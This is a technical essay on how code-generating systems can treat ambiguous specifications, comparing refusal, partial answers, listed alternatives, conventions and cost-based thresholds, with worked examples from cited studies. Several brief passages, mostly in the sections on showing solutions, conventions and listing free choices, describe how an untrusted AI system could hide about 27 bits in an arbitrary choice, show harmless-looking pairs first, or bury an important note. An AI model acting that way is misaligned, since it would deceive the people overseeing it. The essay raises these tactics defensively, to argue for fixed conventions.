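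In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make a similar distinction for classifiers that can refuse. They divide the gap between a real classifier and an ideal one into several parts. One comes from uncertainty in the task itself, where the input doesn't determine the answer. Others come from a model too limited to represent the right rule and from confidence scores that rank wrong answers above right ones. A better model can reduce these, but not the uncertainty in the task.

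Most of the failures that Ravuri and Amarasinghe found were the model's fault. For 112 of their original 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, the largest group of programs was wrong, and they inspected each case:

| Cause | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Program too slow | 52 |
| Incomplete code or a simple one-line mistake | 22 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Overlooked constraint | 14 |
| Several outputs were valid | 7 |

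Only the seven tasks in the last row were ambiguous in the relevant sense, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe excluded them from their main results. LiveCodeBench is designed to avoid such tasks, so they would be more common elsewhere. Including just these seven reduced coverage at a 2% error rate from 36.8% to 31.1%.

Disagreement also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. When Valentin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of faulty MBPP tasks on which GPT-4o's programs disagreed rose from 54% to 81%. The tasks were the same, so disagreement can't measure ambiguity alone.

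Even the size of the groups can mislead. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives an example of two tasks, each with ten programs that split into groups of eight and two. The correctness of the programs differed between the tasks. The paper attributes this to how far apart the behaviors of the two groups were, which a count of the groups does not measure.

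Conversely, programs can agree even when the task is unclear. On HumanEval, Ravuri and Amarasinghe's system returned four wrong programs with high confidence. In each case, the model had misunderstood the request, and its programs agreed on the same unintended reading. The model solved all four tasks after the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each.

The reasoning behind these methods fails when a task allows several correct outputs. As Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, two programs can then behave differently and both be right. One of their tasks is to replace each question mark in a text with a letter, so that the letters of a second text appear in it in order. For the texts "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are acceptable. Correct programs can end up in many small groups, while programs that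 share a mistake form a larger one. Only 7% of GPT-4o's programs for this task were correct, while 23% shared its most common error.

Dai and colleagues sampled 30 programs for each of 31 contest problems that explicitly accept several outputs. Under one rule, the system returned a program only if at least half of the samples for that problem behaved alike. With DeepSeek-V3, just 12.5% of the programs returned under this rule were correct.

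Their alternative has the model write two more kinds of program. One lists every acceptable output for an input, and the other finds the inputs for which a given output is acceptable. If the two are consistent, the system treats the list as correct and accepts an ordinary program whose outputs all appear in it. On the 31 problems, the returned programs were about 10 percentage points more accurate than under the half-agreement rule, averaged over three models. That sample is too small to rule out chance, and the method used about five times as many tokens as a simple vote. But unlike a vote, a program that lists the acceptable outputs also shows whether there is more than one.

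Errors are much easier to separate from ambiguity in a formal task, because the system can first use a proof checker to discard every program it can't prove correct. Any disagreement that remains on permitted inputs comes from the specification, not from the model's mistakes. None of these studies had a formal specification to check programs against, and their systems refused mostly because of programs that a checker would have discarded. Coverage figures such as 15.6% and 36.8% are therefore probably poor estimates of how often ambiguity would force a system to refuse formal tasks.

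## What can a system do short of refusing the whole task?

A specification that allows two outputs for some input may still settle most of the task. Other inputs may have only one acceptable output, and even the two outputs often agree in part. A system can therefore give some answer without refusing the whole task or guessing what the specification's author meant. It can do this in at least five ways, each of which fails on some ordinary task.

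### Refusing only the doubtful inputs

A system that follows the unanimity rule refuses individual inputs instead of whole tasks. It waits for an input, substitutes it into the specification, and uses a solver to look for an acceptable output and then a second, different one. It answers only if the solver proves that no second one exists.

The hours-minutes-seconds specification of Kuncak and colleagues, which wrongly allows both minutes and seconds to reach 60, shows how much this can save. An extra 3,600 seconds only raises the hours by one, so the number of acceptable outputs depends only on R, the remainder after taking out the full hours, H.

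Minutes and seconds together account for 60m + s seconds, which can be anything from 0 to 3,660. This total must equal R if h = H. It can also equal R + 3,600 if h = H − 1, but only when R is at most 60. In addition, 60 seconds can often stand in for one minute. Together, these two kinds of freedom produce four ambiguous cases:

| Remainder R | Acceptable outputs | Number of remainders |
|---|---|---|
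| 0 | (H, 0, 0), (H − 1, 60, 0), (H − 1, 59, 60) | 1 |
| 1 to 59 | (H, 0, R), (H − 1, 60, R) | 59 |
| 60 | (H, 1, 0), (H, 0, 60), (H − 1, 60, 60) | 1 |
| 120, 180, …, 3,540 | (H, R/60, 0), (H, R/60 − 1, 60) | 58 |

These add up to the 119 ambiguous inputs in every 3,600, or about 3.3%, and the system can convert all the others.

A system doesn't need to run a solver for every input. Kuncak and colleagues turn constraints into code by eliminating the unknown outputs, which leaves a condition on the input alone. Applying the same technique to the formula that compares two copies of the specification would give a condition equivalent to "R is at most 60, or R is a multiple of 60", which a program can check almost instantly.

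But the 3.3% figure holds only if all remainders are equally common, which is rarely true of real inputs. Every whole number of minutes is ambiguous, so if a calendar stored meeting lengths in seconds and sent values like 1,800 and 2,700, the system would refuse all of them.

Refusing individual inputs also delays the discovery of the ambiguity. A compiler's warning reaches the author while they are still working on the specification. A refused input may turn up years later, when the user has never seen the specification or when a larger program can't continue without an answer.

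This policy works better in a spreadsheet, because the user can see all the inputs at once. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes Excel prototypes that run every program consistent with the user's examples on each new row and highlight the rows where the outputs differ. Suppose the only example turns (425)-706-7709 into 425-706-7709. One program that fits joins the three numbers with hyphens. Another takes the first number and adds the last nine characters of the input. For 510.220.5586, the first program returns 510-220-5586 and the second returns 510.220.5586, so the prototypes would highlight that row for the user to check.

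A system that refuses only ambiguous inputs would still refuse almost every request to split a set into two nearly equal parts, because only the empty set has a unique split.

### Returning what all solutions share

An ambiguous input may still determine part of the answer. For 300 seconds, the acceptable outputs are (0, 5, 0) and (0, 4, 60), which both have zero hours, so a system could return the hours and leave the other two fields blank. It could return one field in this way for 117 of the 119 ambiguous remainders, because 58 determine the hours and 59 determine the seconds. The other two remainders, 0 and 60, determine none of the three fields.

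Database researchers have studied such partial results for decades, because real tables have gaps. A certain answer to a query is one that holds however the gaps are filled. *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984) gives the example of a table of three suppliers that lists Smith's location as London but has no location for Brown or Jones. If a user asks who is in London, the only certain answer is Smith, although Brown and Jones could be there too.

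Imieliński and Lipski require a system that answers queries about such tables to be safe and complete. It is safe if no incorrect conclusion follows from its results, and complete if users can derive every valid conclusion that the query language can express.

A system that blanks out each uncertain field separately may not achieve completeness, because it can lose facts that involve several fields. The acceptable outputs for 3,630 seconds are (1, 0, 30) and (0, 60, 30). The hours and minutes are both uncertain, but 60h + m equals 60 in both outputs, so the total number of full minutes is certain. Blanking out the hours and minutes loses that total. Imieliński and Lipski solve a similar problem by naming the unknown values. In one of their tables, x teaches the databases course on both Monday and Thursday, so it is certain that the same person teaches on both days, even though nobody knows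 who it is.

Tables can also contradict themselves, especially when they combine data from several sources. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, extended the idea to this case. Chomicki (2007), in *Consistent Query Answering*, illustrates it with a table of employees' locations:

| Name | Campus | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | North | Bell |
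| Mary | North | Knox |
| John | South | Hayes |

Each employee is supposed to have only one location, so the two rows for Mary conflict. A repair is a consistent table that differs from the original as little as possible. Here there are two repairs, each deleting one of Mary's rows. An answer is consistent if the query returns it in both repairs. A query for complete rows has only one consistent answer, (John, South, Hayes). A query for names and campuses has two, (Mary, North) and (John, South). Deleting both of Mary's rows would also have removed the contradiction, but it would have lost her campus, on which the two rows agree.

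The system usually can't list all the repairs. If 40 employees each have two conflicting rows, there are 2⁴⁰ repairs, or about 1.1 trillion. For some queries, the system can avoid listing them by rewriting the query. For example, it can find the complete rows that appear in every repair by selecting each row whose name never appears with a different building. For other queries, even some simple ones that combine two tables, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every database.

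The more serious complaint is that the system may have nothing to return. Gheerbrant and Sirangelo (2019), in *Best Answers over Incomplete Data*, note that queries often have few or no certain answers. They study a weaker standard, under which an answer is best if no other answer is true in all the same cases and at least one more.

One of their examples amounts to asking whom a member of a club nominated for president. The club's list of members contains Ann and one illegible name. Another record shows that somebody, whose name is also illegible, nominated themselves. No answer is certain, because that person may not be a member. "Ann" is right if that person is Ann, and "the illegible member" is right if it is the other member. "Whoever nominated themselves" is right in both cases, so it is the best answer. A best answer requires no model of the author, but unlike a certain answer, it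 can be wrong.

Neither standard helps with splitting a class of 30 pupils into two equal teams. The only certain facts are general ones, such as that each team has 15 members. No pupil is certain to be in the first team. Each pupil is in it under a different set of splits, and none of these sets contains another, so all the pupils tie for best.

### Skeptical and credulous reasoning

Logicians face a similar choice with default rules, which normally hold but have exceptions. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually aren't. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two coherent sets of conclusions, called extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

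*Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) describes three policies for such cases. A reasoner can pick one extension arbitrarily, accept whatever appears in at least one extension, or accept only what appears in all of them. Logicians call the last policy skeptical and the other two credulous. A skeptical reasoner concludes nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist, while one who accepts whatever appears in at least one extension concludes both that he is and that he isn't.

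Certain answers correspond to skeptical reasoning, which aims to find uncontested conclusions, for instance when updating a store of knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). Credulous reasoning gives an overview of the possible conclusions, from which someone can choose based on preferences or values. This is closer to showing an author several solutions.

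Logicians have also complained that skeptical reasoning yields too little. Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic (2015), in *On Supported Inference and Extension Selection in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, point out that when there are many extensions, few arguments, if any, appear in all of them. In one of their examples, which has eight arguments and five extensions, no argument appears in all five, but one appears in four. They propose counting how many extensions contain each argument and keeping only the extensions that score best. Under one version of this rule, four extensions remain, all containing that argument, so a skeptical reasoner can accept it.

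A system can count how often each value appears among the acceptable outputs without knowing anything about the author, but a value's frequency is poor evidence of what the author wanted. For an input of zero seconds, the acceptable outputs, written as (hours, minutes, seconds), are (0, 0, 0), (−1, 60, 0) and (−1, 59, 60). Two of the three have −1 hours, and two have 0 seconds. The only output with both of these majority values is (−1, 60, 0), which no author would want.

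Even a conclusion that appears in every extension may be unsafe. Horty imagines someone whose parents are both about to die, leaving half a million dollars each. This person wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, which they will lose unless they inherit at least half a million. They get letters from their brother and sister, neither of whom has ever been wrong. The brother writes that he will get the father's money and the person will get the mother's. The sister writes that she will get the mother's money and the person will get the father's. In both extensions the person inherits half a million, so skeptical reasoning supports the deposit. But the letters contradict each other, so at least one sibling is mistaken, and perhaps both are.

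Horty concludes that reasoners shouldn't automatically accept what all extensions share. In earlier work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that whether to accept it depends on how serious an error would be. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that Horty's examples don't invalidate the inference, and that some stop being a problem once the formal description includes everything relevant. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, in *On Floating Conclusions*, observe that the right answer seems to vary between examples, and look for a rule that explains why.

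Agreement among solutions is more reliable in formal tasks, because a checker can verify that every solution satisfies the specification. Anything all solutions share must then hold for the intended solution too, as long as the specification permits that solution. If a mistaken constraint excludes it, the other solutions can all agree and still be wrong.

### Showing several solutions

A system can return all the solutions and let someone choose, instead of keeping only what they share. This works well when there are few solutions. In the hours-minutes-seconds task, no input has more than three acceptable outputs, and most people would quickly spot the intended one.

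For larger sets, the system can return a description. Kuncak and colleagues work through the equation 3b − 5d = s, which has infinitely many whole-number solutions for any given s. Two formulas cover them all:

b = 2s + 5α and d = s + 3α, where α is any whole number

For s = 1, setting α to 0, 1 and 2 gives the pairs (2, 1), (7, 4) and (12, 7). Imieliński and Lipski use tables whose rows can have conditions attached. They use one such table to record that either Smith in London or Brown in New York, but not both, supplies nails.

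Tools that learn from examples also need compact descriptions of the possible programs. A 12-character output, such as 425-706-7709, can be divided into consecutive pieces in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, but the pieces all come from only 78 stretches of characters. Gulwani and colleagues store the ways of producing each stretch once and represent each whole program as a path through the stretches. The software can then run or compare all the programs without writing them out.

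Such a description suits a computer but not necessarily a person. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues mention sets of 10³⁰ consistent programs and consider a flat list of them unusable. Even a single program can be hard to understand. After Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program in one of its tools, an expert user complained, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

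Mayer and colleagues built an interface that describes the programs in English and lets users browse alternatives for each part. In their study, users with this interface made significantly fewer errors and took no longer. Another version had users choose the output they wanted when the programs disagreed. It also reduced errors, and participants slightly preferred it, but asking the user is not one of the five responses considered here.

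An option that takes less work for the user is to show two rival programs and an input on which they behave differently. The user then only has to compare two outputs, however many programs fit. Mayer and colleagues credit this method to earlier work by Jha and others. Kuncak and colleagues' compiler gives a warning in the same form, with two readings of zero seconds.

But one pair may reveal only part of the problem. The warning shows (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 59, 60), so the author might forbid 60 seconds but overlook the limit on minutes. The next check would then find (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 60, 0). This may take several rounds, and an untrusted system could choose to show harmless-looking pairs first.

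All versions of this response need someone available and able to choose. They also become less useful as the solutions become more alike. The 155,117,520 ways to split a class of 30 are too many to list, and the shortest description of them, "any split into two teams of 15", is what the author already wrote. A doctor shown two rival splits would learn that the specification doesn't determine the treatment groups, but a teacher would learn nothing useful.

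### Choosing by a published rule

A convention is a fixed public rule that selects the same solution for every author. Haskell's defaulting rule, which tries Integer before Double, is one example. Another is lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. For the time conversion, the system could choose the acceptable output with the fewest hours, breaking ties by the fewest minutes and then the fewest seconds.

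A published ordering makes an arbitrary choice repeatable. Horty considers it sensible to pick an extension arbitrarily but hard to express this policy in a logic, because two reasoners could pick different extensions, as could one reasoner on different days. A published ordering removes that difficulty. Kuncak and colleagues' compiler makes its choices for sets when it generates the code, so the resulting program is deterministic, but the program's author can't predict the choice without knowing the rule behind it.

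A convention is especially useful when the system is untrusted, because it leaves the system nothing to choose. A system free to choose any split of a class of 30 could hide about 27 bits of information in its answer. If a checker accepts only the first solution in a fixed order, the system can return only one answer. This makes the proof harder, because the system must show that no other solution comes earlier in the order. Djinnlang's Sudoku specification, which requires the smallest completion of a grid, has the same drawback.

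The rule must also select a solution whenever one exists. A task that asks for any whole number below the input has no smallest solution, because the negative numbers go on forever. Picking the first solution in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … avoids this problem.

Always choosing the lexicographically smallest output makes answers predictable, but they can still be wrong. In the time conversion, this rule gives (−1, 59, 60) for zero seconds and (0, 4, 60) for 300 seconds. It gives the unintended output for all 119 ambiguous remainders, while choosing the largest gives the intended output for all of them. Both rules are equally simple, and nothing in the specification favors either.

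Another common convention is to prefer a minimal model, a solution that contains nothing unnecessary. This often works badly when the author has forgotten a constraint, because the missing constraint may be the one that required something to be included. The faulty specification for the common elements of two lists doesn't require every shared element to appear, so its minimal solution is the empty list for any input. The same is true of the faulty specification for sorting a list and removing repeats. Preferring the largest solution would fix both, but would fail when the author had forgotten an upper limit.

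Tools that learn from examples usually favor simple programs. Gulwani and colleagues justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler explanation is usually correct. The rule works often enough to be popular, but its failures are easy to miss. Mayer and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, an author of Excel textbooks, as saying that the FlashFill feature "can also lead to lots of bad data". He says most results will be fine, but users may not notice the exceptions unless they check very carefully.

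### Answering and listing the free choices

A system can also return one solution and a list of the choices the specification left open. It can produce the list by using a solver to check, for each field of the output, whether any acceptable output has a different value in that field. If none does, the specification forces the value. For an input of 300 seconds, three such checks show that the specification forces the hours but not the minutes or seconds.

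The list should also record how the open choices depend on each other. Someone who reads only that the minutes could be 4 and the seconds could be 60 might change one without the other and get the wrong total. Adding a complete alternative, such as (0, 4, 60), prevents this.

The warning from Kuncak and colleagues' compiler is a basic version of this, but it doesn't show which of its two outputs the program will return or which other inputs are affected.

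This response suits the set-splitting task better than refusal does. The system could return a split and note that the specification determined only the sizes of the two parts. The teacher can ignore the note and use the teams. The doctor learns that the specification didn't require random assignment, so the split may not be random.

Noting which choices were free helps only if someone reads the note before using the answer and recognizes which choices matter. Neither is likely if another program consumes the output, or if a large system produces thousands of notes that are nearly all harmless. An untrusted system could bury the important note among the harmless ones. It could also disclose a dangerous choice openly, since an accurate note that a choice was free doesn't reveal that the system picked a bad option.

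The table compares all five responses on two tasks, converting 300 seconds with the faulty specification and splitting 30 pupils into two equal teams.

| Response | 300 seconds | 30 pupils | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the input | No answer | No answer | The user can manage without an answer |
| Return what all solutions share | 0 hours, the rest blank | Two teams of 15, no names | A partial answer is useful |
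| Show several solutions | (0, 5, 0) and (0, 4, 60) | Two of 155,117,520 splits | Someone can choose |
| Apply a convention (smallest first) | (0, 4, 60) | The first 15 names in the alphabet form one team | The rule happens to suit the task |
| Answer and list free choices | (0, 5, 0) or (0, 4, 60), noting that only the hours were forced | Any split, noting that only the sizes were forced | Someone reads the note in time |

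A designer can also combine these options. For example, the system could pick a solution by a convention and still list what the specification left open. The convention would keep an untrusted system from choosing the solution itself, and the list would show the specification's author where a different convention would have given a different answer. For the time conversion, the author would still receive (0, 4, 60) for five minutes, but with (0, 5, 0) next to it.

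## How much ambiguity should trigger refusal?

A system that can refuse, or give one of the partial answers just described, needs a threshold for how much ambiguity it will accept before it stops answering normally. Djinnlang sets the threshold at zero. This requires only an equivalence standard, but it means the system refuses the teacher's task of forming two teams as well as the doctor's task of forming treatment groups. Higher thresholds lead to fewer refusals, but nearly all of them require information the specification doesn't contain.

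### Counting solutions

A designer could have the system refuse only if a task has more than, say, ten solutions. But the number of solutions depends on how the task's author writes the output, even when nothing else changes.

The faulty search specification accepts both true and false for an item that is in the list, so it has two acceptable outputs. If the author instead declares the output as an 8-bit number, with 0 meaning false and any other number meaning true, as in C, the same specification has 256. With a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion. Under a limit of ten acceptable outputs, a system would accept the first version and refuse the other two, although the possible mistake is the same in all three.

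The proportion of wrong outputs is no more reliable. In the 8-bit version it falls from one in two to one in 256, because there are 255 ways to write "true" and one way to write "false". Rewording the task to add an unused output field with 1,000 possible values also multiplies the number of solutions by 1,000.

A coarser equivalence standard fixes these cases by treating all the nonzero numbers as one answer and ignoring the unused field. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) similarly argues that programs written by language models should be grouped by behavior rather than text, because a model spreads its probability over many programs that do the same thing. But the equivalence standard then largely determines which tasks are refused. Once it has merged all outputs whose differences don't matter, any solutions that remain separate differ in ways that do matter,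 so there is little reason to accept a task with ten of them.

Giving every reading of a task equal weight causes the same problem. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares two options in two possible states. The first option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the second option is worth 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option has the higher average, 5 to 4. But if we describe the second state as two separate states with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option is better.

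### Measuring the difference

A threshold can also depend on the share of inputs for which the solutions differ. For the original hours-minutes-seconds specification, that share is 3.3% if every input has equal weight, but 100% if the inputs come from a calendar that uses only whole minutes. With a limit of 5%, the system would accept the task in the first case and refuse it in the second.

Weighting inputs equally also brings back the problem with counting. Suppose a specification for grading exams is ambiguous only for a score of exactly 50 out of 100. That is one of 101 possible scores, or about 1%. If the author stores scores in hundredths of a point, the ambiguous score is one of 10,001, or about 0.01%, although just as many students score 50.

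The weights could come from the task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* compares programs on tests whose distribution depends on the task description, so edge cases that the description leaves undefined count for less. This helps find programs that do essentially the same thing, but it seems risky for a machine that refuses ambiguous tasks, because the ambiguity is often in those edge cases.

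Another option is to tolerate solutions whose outputs differ only slightly. This suits numerical work. A specification for a square root accurate to within 0.001 allows many outputs, but no two are more than 0.002 apart. But the designer has to replace the equivalence standard with a measure of distance, and distance is often a poor guide to harm. Two bank account numbers can differ by 1 and belong to different people. In the time conversion, (0, 5, 0) and (0, 4, 60) differ by 60 in one field but represent the same length of time.

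The distance between programs gives some information about whether they are correct. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested several uncertainty scores on programs that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. One score that uses distance had a correlation of −0.62 with the programs' test results, compared with −0.24 for semantic entropy, which measures only how the programs divide into groups. The system refuses when the score exceeds a limit, which the researchers chose by cross-validation on tasks with known results. Someone who has just written a new specification has no such results to use in choosing a limit.

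### Chow's rule

None of these thresholds takes into account how likely an answer is to be right or how much a mistake would cost. A rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 uses both. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a refusal costs 1 and a wrong answer costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

(1 − p) × c

The system should answer only if this is less than 1, the cost of refusing. Rearranging gives

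p > 1 − 1/c

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is, on average, half as bad as a refusal in the first case and ten times as bad in the second, so the system should answer in the first and refuse in the second. If a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal, the system never has a reason to refuse.

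The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a refusal at 0.2, and arrives at the same threshold of 0.8. The system also doesn't need an exact value for p, only whether p is above or below the threshold.

For ambiguous tasks, p is the probability that the author would accept the answer, which depends little on the number of solutions. The teacher would accept any of the 155,117,520 ways to split a class of 30, so p is 1 for each. The doctor would almost certainly reject an alphabetical split, so p is close to 0. If the system considers both kinds of author equally likely, p is about 0.5, and it should give an alphabetical split only if c is less than 2.

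Some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) accounts for this by stating the rule in terms of expected loss. The system answers if the expected loss from answering is less than the loss from refusing. Suppose an answer has a 0.95 probability of being right, a 0.04 probability of a minor error with a loss of 2, and a 0.01 probability of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.08 + 10 = 10.08, so the system should refuse if the loss from refusing is smaller than that. If every mistake had a loss of 5, the expected loss would be only 0.25, and the same 95% chance of being right would be enough to answer whenever the loss from refusing is above 0.25.

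### Who sets the cost?

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests for language models should state the threshold in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of c − 1. For t = 0.8, the penalty is 4. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

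Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the real-world harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer an explicit threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, to leaving the model to guess.

In earlier work, a model trained to follow the threshold in its instructions behaved almost the same whatever the threshold was. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a training step that rescales the rewards and usually cancels the effect of the penalty's size. They removed that step and, to keep training stable, reduced the rewards at high thresholds. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%.

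This shows that a single model can learn to respond to the threshold, but not that it meets the target. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of its answers should have been right. That threshold corresponds to c = 10, so its 19% error rate gives an average penalty of 1.9 per answer. On these averages, the model would have done better to refuse every question.

A designer who can't say how bad a refusal is compared with an error can set a target instead. Franc and colleagues consider two such targets. In one, the system answers as often as possible while keeping its error rate below a limit. In the other, it answers a given share of inputs with as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the system refuses when the expected loss from answering is above a cutoff. When the loss is exactly at the cutoff, the system sometimes has to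 choose at random whether to answer.

Suppose a system receives four kinds of task equally often, and its chances of being right on them are 99%, 90%, 70% and 50%. At most 5% of its answers may be wrong. If it answers all tasks of the first two kinds, its error rate is 5.5%, slightly above the limit. It can answer the most tasks within the limit by answering all of the first kind and a random 80% of the second, which is 45% of all tasks. The limit therefore implies a cutoff of p = 0.9, as if a mistake were ten times as bad as a refusal. With a different mix of tasks, the same limit would imply a different ratio.

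When a system can make two kinds of mistake, it makes sense to set a separate target for each. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, limit each kind and minimize refusals. The designer of a system that screens commands, for instance, could require it to pass at most 0.1% of dangerous commands as safe and block at most 5% of safe ones. It may be impossible to meet both limits unless the system can refuse to classify some commands.

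### When the probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimates are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results on satellite and aerial images.

For code, a common substitute for p is agreement among sampled programs. CodeRefuser, described in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), has two modes. In one, it refuses if no group of programs that behave alike is large enough, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe's system does. In the other, it refuses if the programs are spread too evenly among the groups, as measured by entropy.

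The two modes can give different results. If 80% of the programs are in one group and 20% are in a second, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. If the 20% are instead spread over 20 groups of 1% each, the entropy rises to about 1.59 bits. With an entropy limit of 1 bit, the system would answer in the first case and refuse in the second, although the leading group is the same size in both. Entropy therefore retains some of the weakness of counting, because it rises when the rival readings are divided more finely.

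Neither mode helps if a model is confidently wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that keeping only the least uncertain programs raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. In one case, the 25% of CodeLlama's programs ranked as most certain all failed. Raising the threshold in such a case removes correct programs and keeps wrong ones.

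### Judging by the worst case

A system can compare worst cases even without probabilities. Suppose a specification for rounding prices to whole dollars requires only that the result be within 50 cents of the price, so both $2 and $3 are acceptable for $2.50. The author wanted halves rounded in one particular direction, but the system doesn't know which. Suppose also that the system can only write programs that round halves up, so it must either write one or refuse. The penalty is 1 for refusing and 1.5 for a wrong answer.

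Under minimax loss, the system chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the option's loss minus the loss of the best available option for the same reading.

| Option | Loss if the author meant "up" | Loss if the author meant "down" | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round up | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
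| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the author meant "down", the system's better option is to refuse, for a loss of 1, so rounding up has a regret of only 0.5. If the author meant "up", refusing has a regret of 1. The system therefore refuses under minimax loss but rounds up under minimax regret. With these two options, it refuses under minimax loss whenever c is more than 1, and under minimax regret whenever c is more than 2.

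Now suppose the system can also round halves down. For each reading, some option then has zero loss, so every regret equals the corresponding loss. Rounding either way has a worst regret of 1.5 and refusing has a worst regret of 1, so minimax regret now also favors refusal. Adding an option that the system doesn't choose has changed how the rule ranks the other two. Critics have long considered this a flaw in minimax regret.

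If the system can write a program for either reading, both worst-case rules make it refuse whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. They give a reading with a one-in-a-million chance of being right as much weight as any other. They are therefore only slightly more tolerant than a rule that refuses whenever a second solution exists, since they ignore only differences that do less harm than a refusal. They also depend on which readings are listed, so the teacher gets a refusal too if the list includes the doctor's reading.

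Minimax regret is more useful when the choice is among many imperfect answers. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) studies tasks in which constraints determine the permitted solutions, but the system knows each solution's value to the user only within bounds. In one example, five permitted choices have worst regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15. The system would recommend the second, because no other choice can be better by more than 7. If 7 is still too much, it asks the user for more information. A designer could have the system refuse when even the smallest worst regret exceeds a threshold.

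Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that many people consider minimax regret too cautious, but reply that bounds on what a user wants are often much easier to obtain than probabilities, and that a good average doesn't help a user whose own result is far from the best. Minimax loss is even more cautious. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that it guards against the worst possible account of what the user values. That account can determine the choice even if every option does badly under it, when it gives little reason to prefer one option over another. Minimax regret penalizes an option only where another would have done better.

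If a decision rule uses no probabilities, treats all states alike, and ignores duplicate readings, then under mild conditions it can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved this in a theorem that the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains in simplified form.

Gustafsson adds two requirements: adding an option must never change the ranking of the others, and an option must rank above another if it is never worse and sometimes better. No consistent ranking that meets these requirements is unaffected by duplicates. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for decisions without probabilities depends on how we divide up the possibilities, so that dependence can't be an objection to equal weights alone.

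Weighting readings by probability avoids the problem, because splitting a reading with probability 0.2 into two with probability 0.1 each leaves every expected loss unchanged. However, this method requires someone to supply the probabilities.

### The complexity gap

The last kind of threshold replaces probabilities with a limit on how complicated the intended program could be. The unanimity rule is useless for learning from examples when every possible program is a candidate. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by having the system return two numbers with its answer. The first, c_low, is the complexity of the simplest rule that fits the examples. The second, c_high, is the complexity of the simplest rule that fits them but gives a different answer for the new input. The answer is guaranteed to be right if the true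 rule's complexity is below c_high. The user decides whether a rule of complexity c_high would be unnatural.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the examples are "no" at 1, 2 and 3, and "yes" at 6, 7 and 8. One way to measure a rule's complexity is to count how often it changes between "no" and "yes" along the line. The simplest rule that fits the examples changes once, somewhere between 3 and 6.

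| New input | Answer | c_low | c_high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Either | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

A rule that returns "yes" at 2.5 needs three changes: to "yes" after 2, back to "no" before 3, and to "yes" again before 6. At 9, returning "no" requires only one extra change. At 4, both "yes" and "no" fit a rule with one change, so the system refuses.

A user who is sure that the true rule changes only once can accept the answers at 2.5 and 9. A user who thinks it might change twice can accept only the answer at 2.5. If three changes are plausible, the user can rely only on the answers at the six examples.

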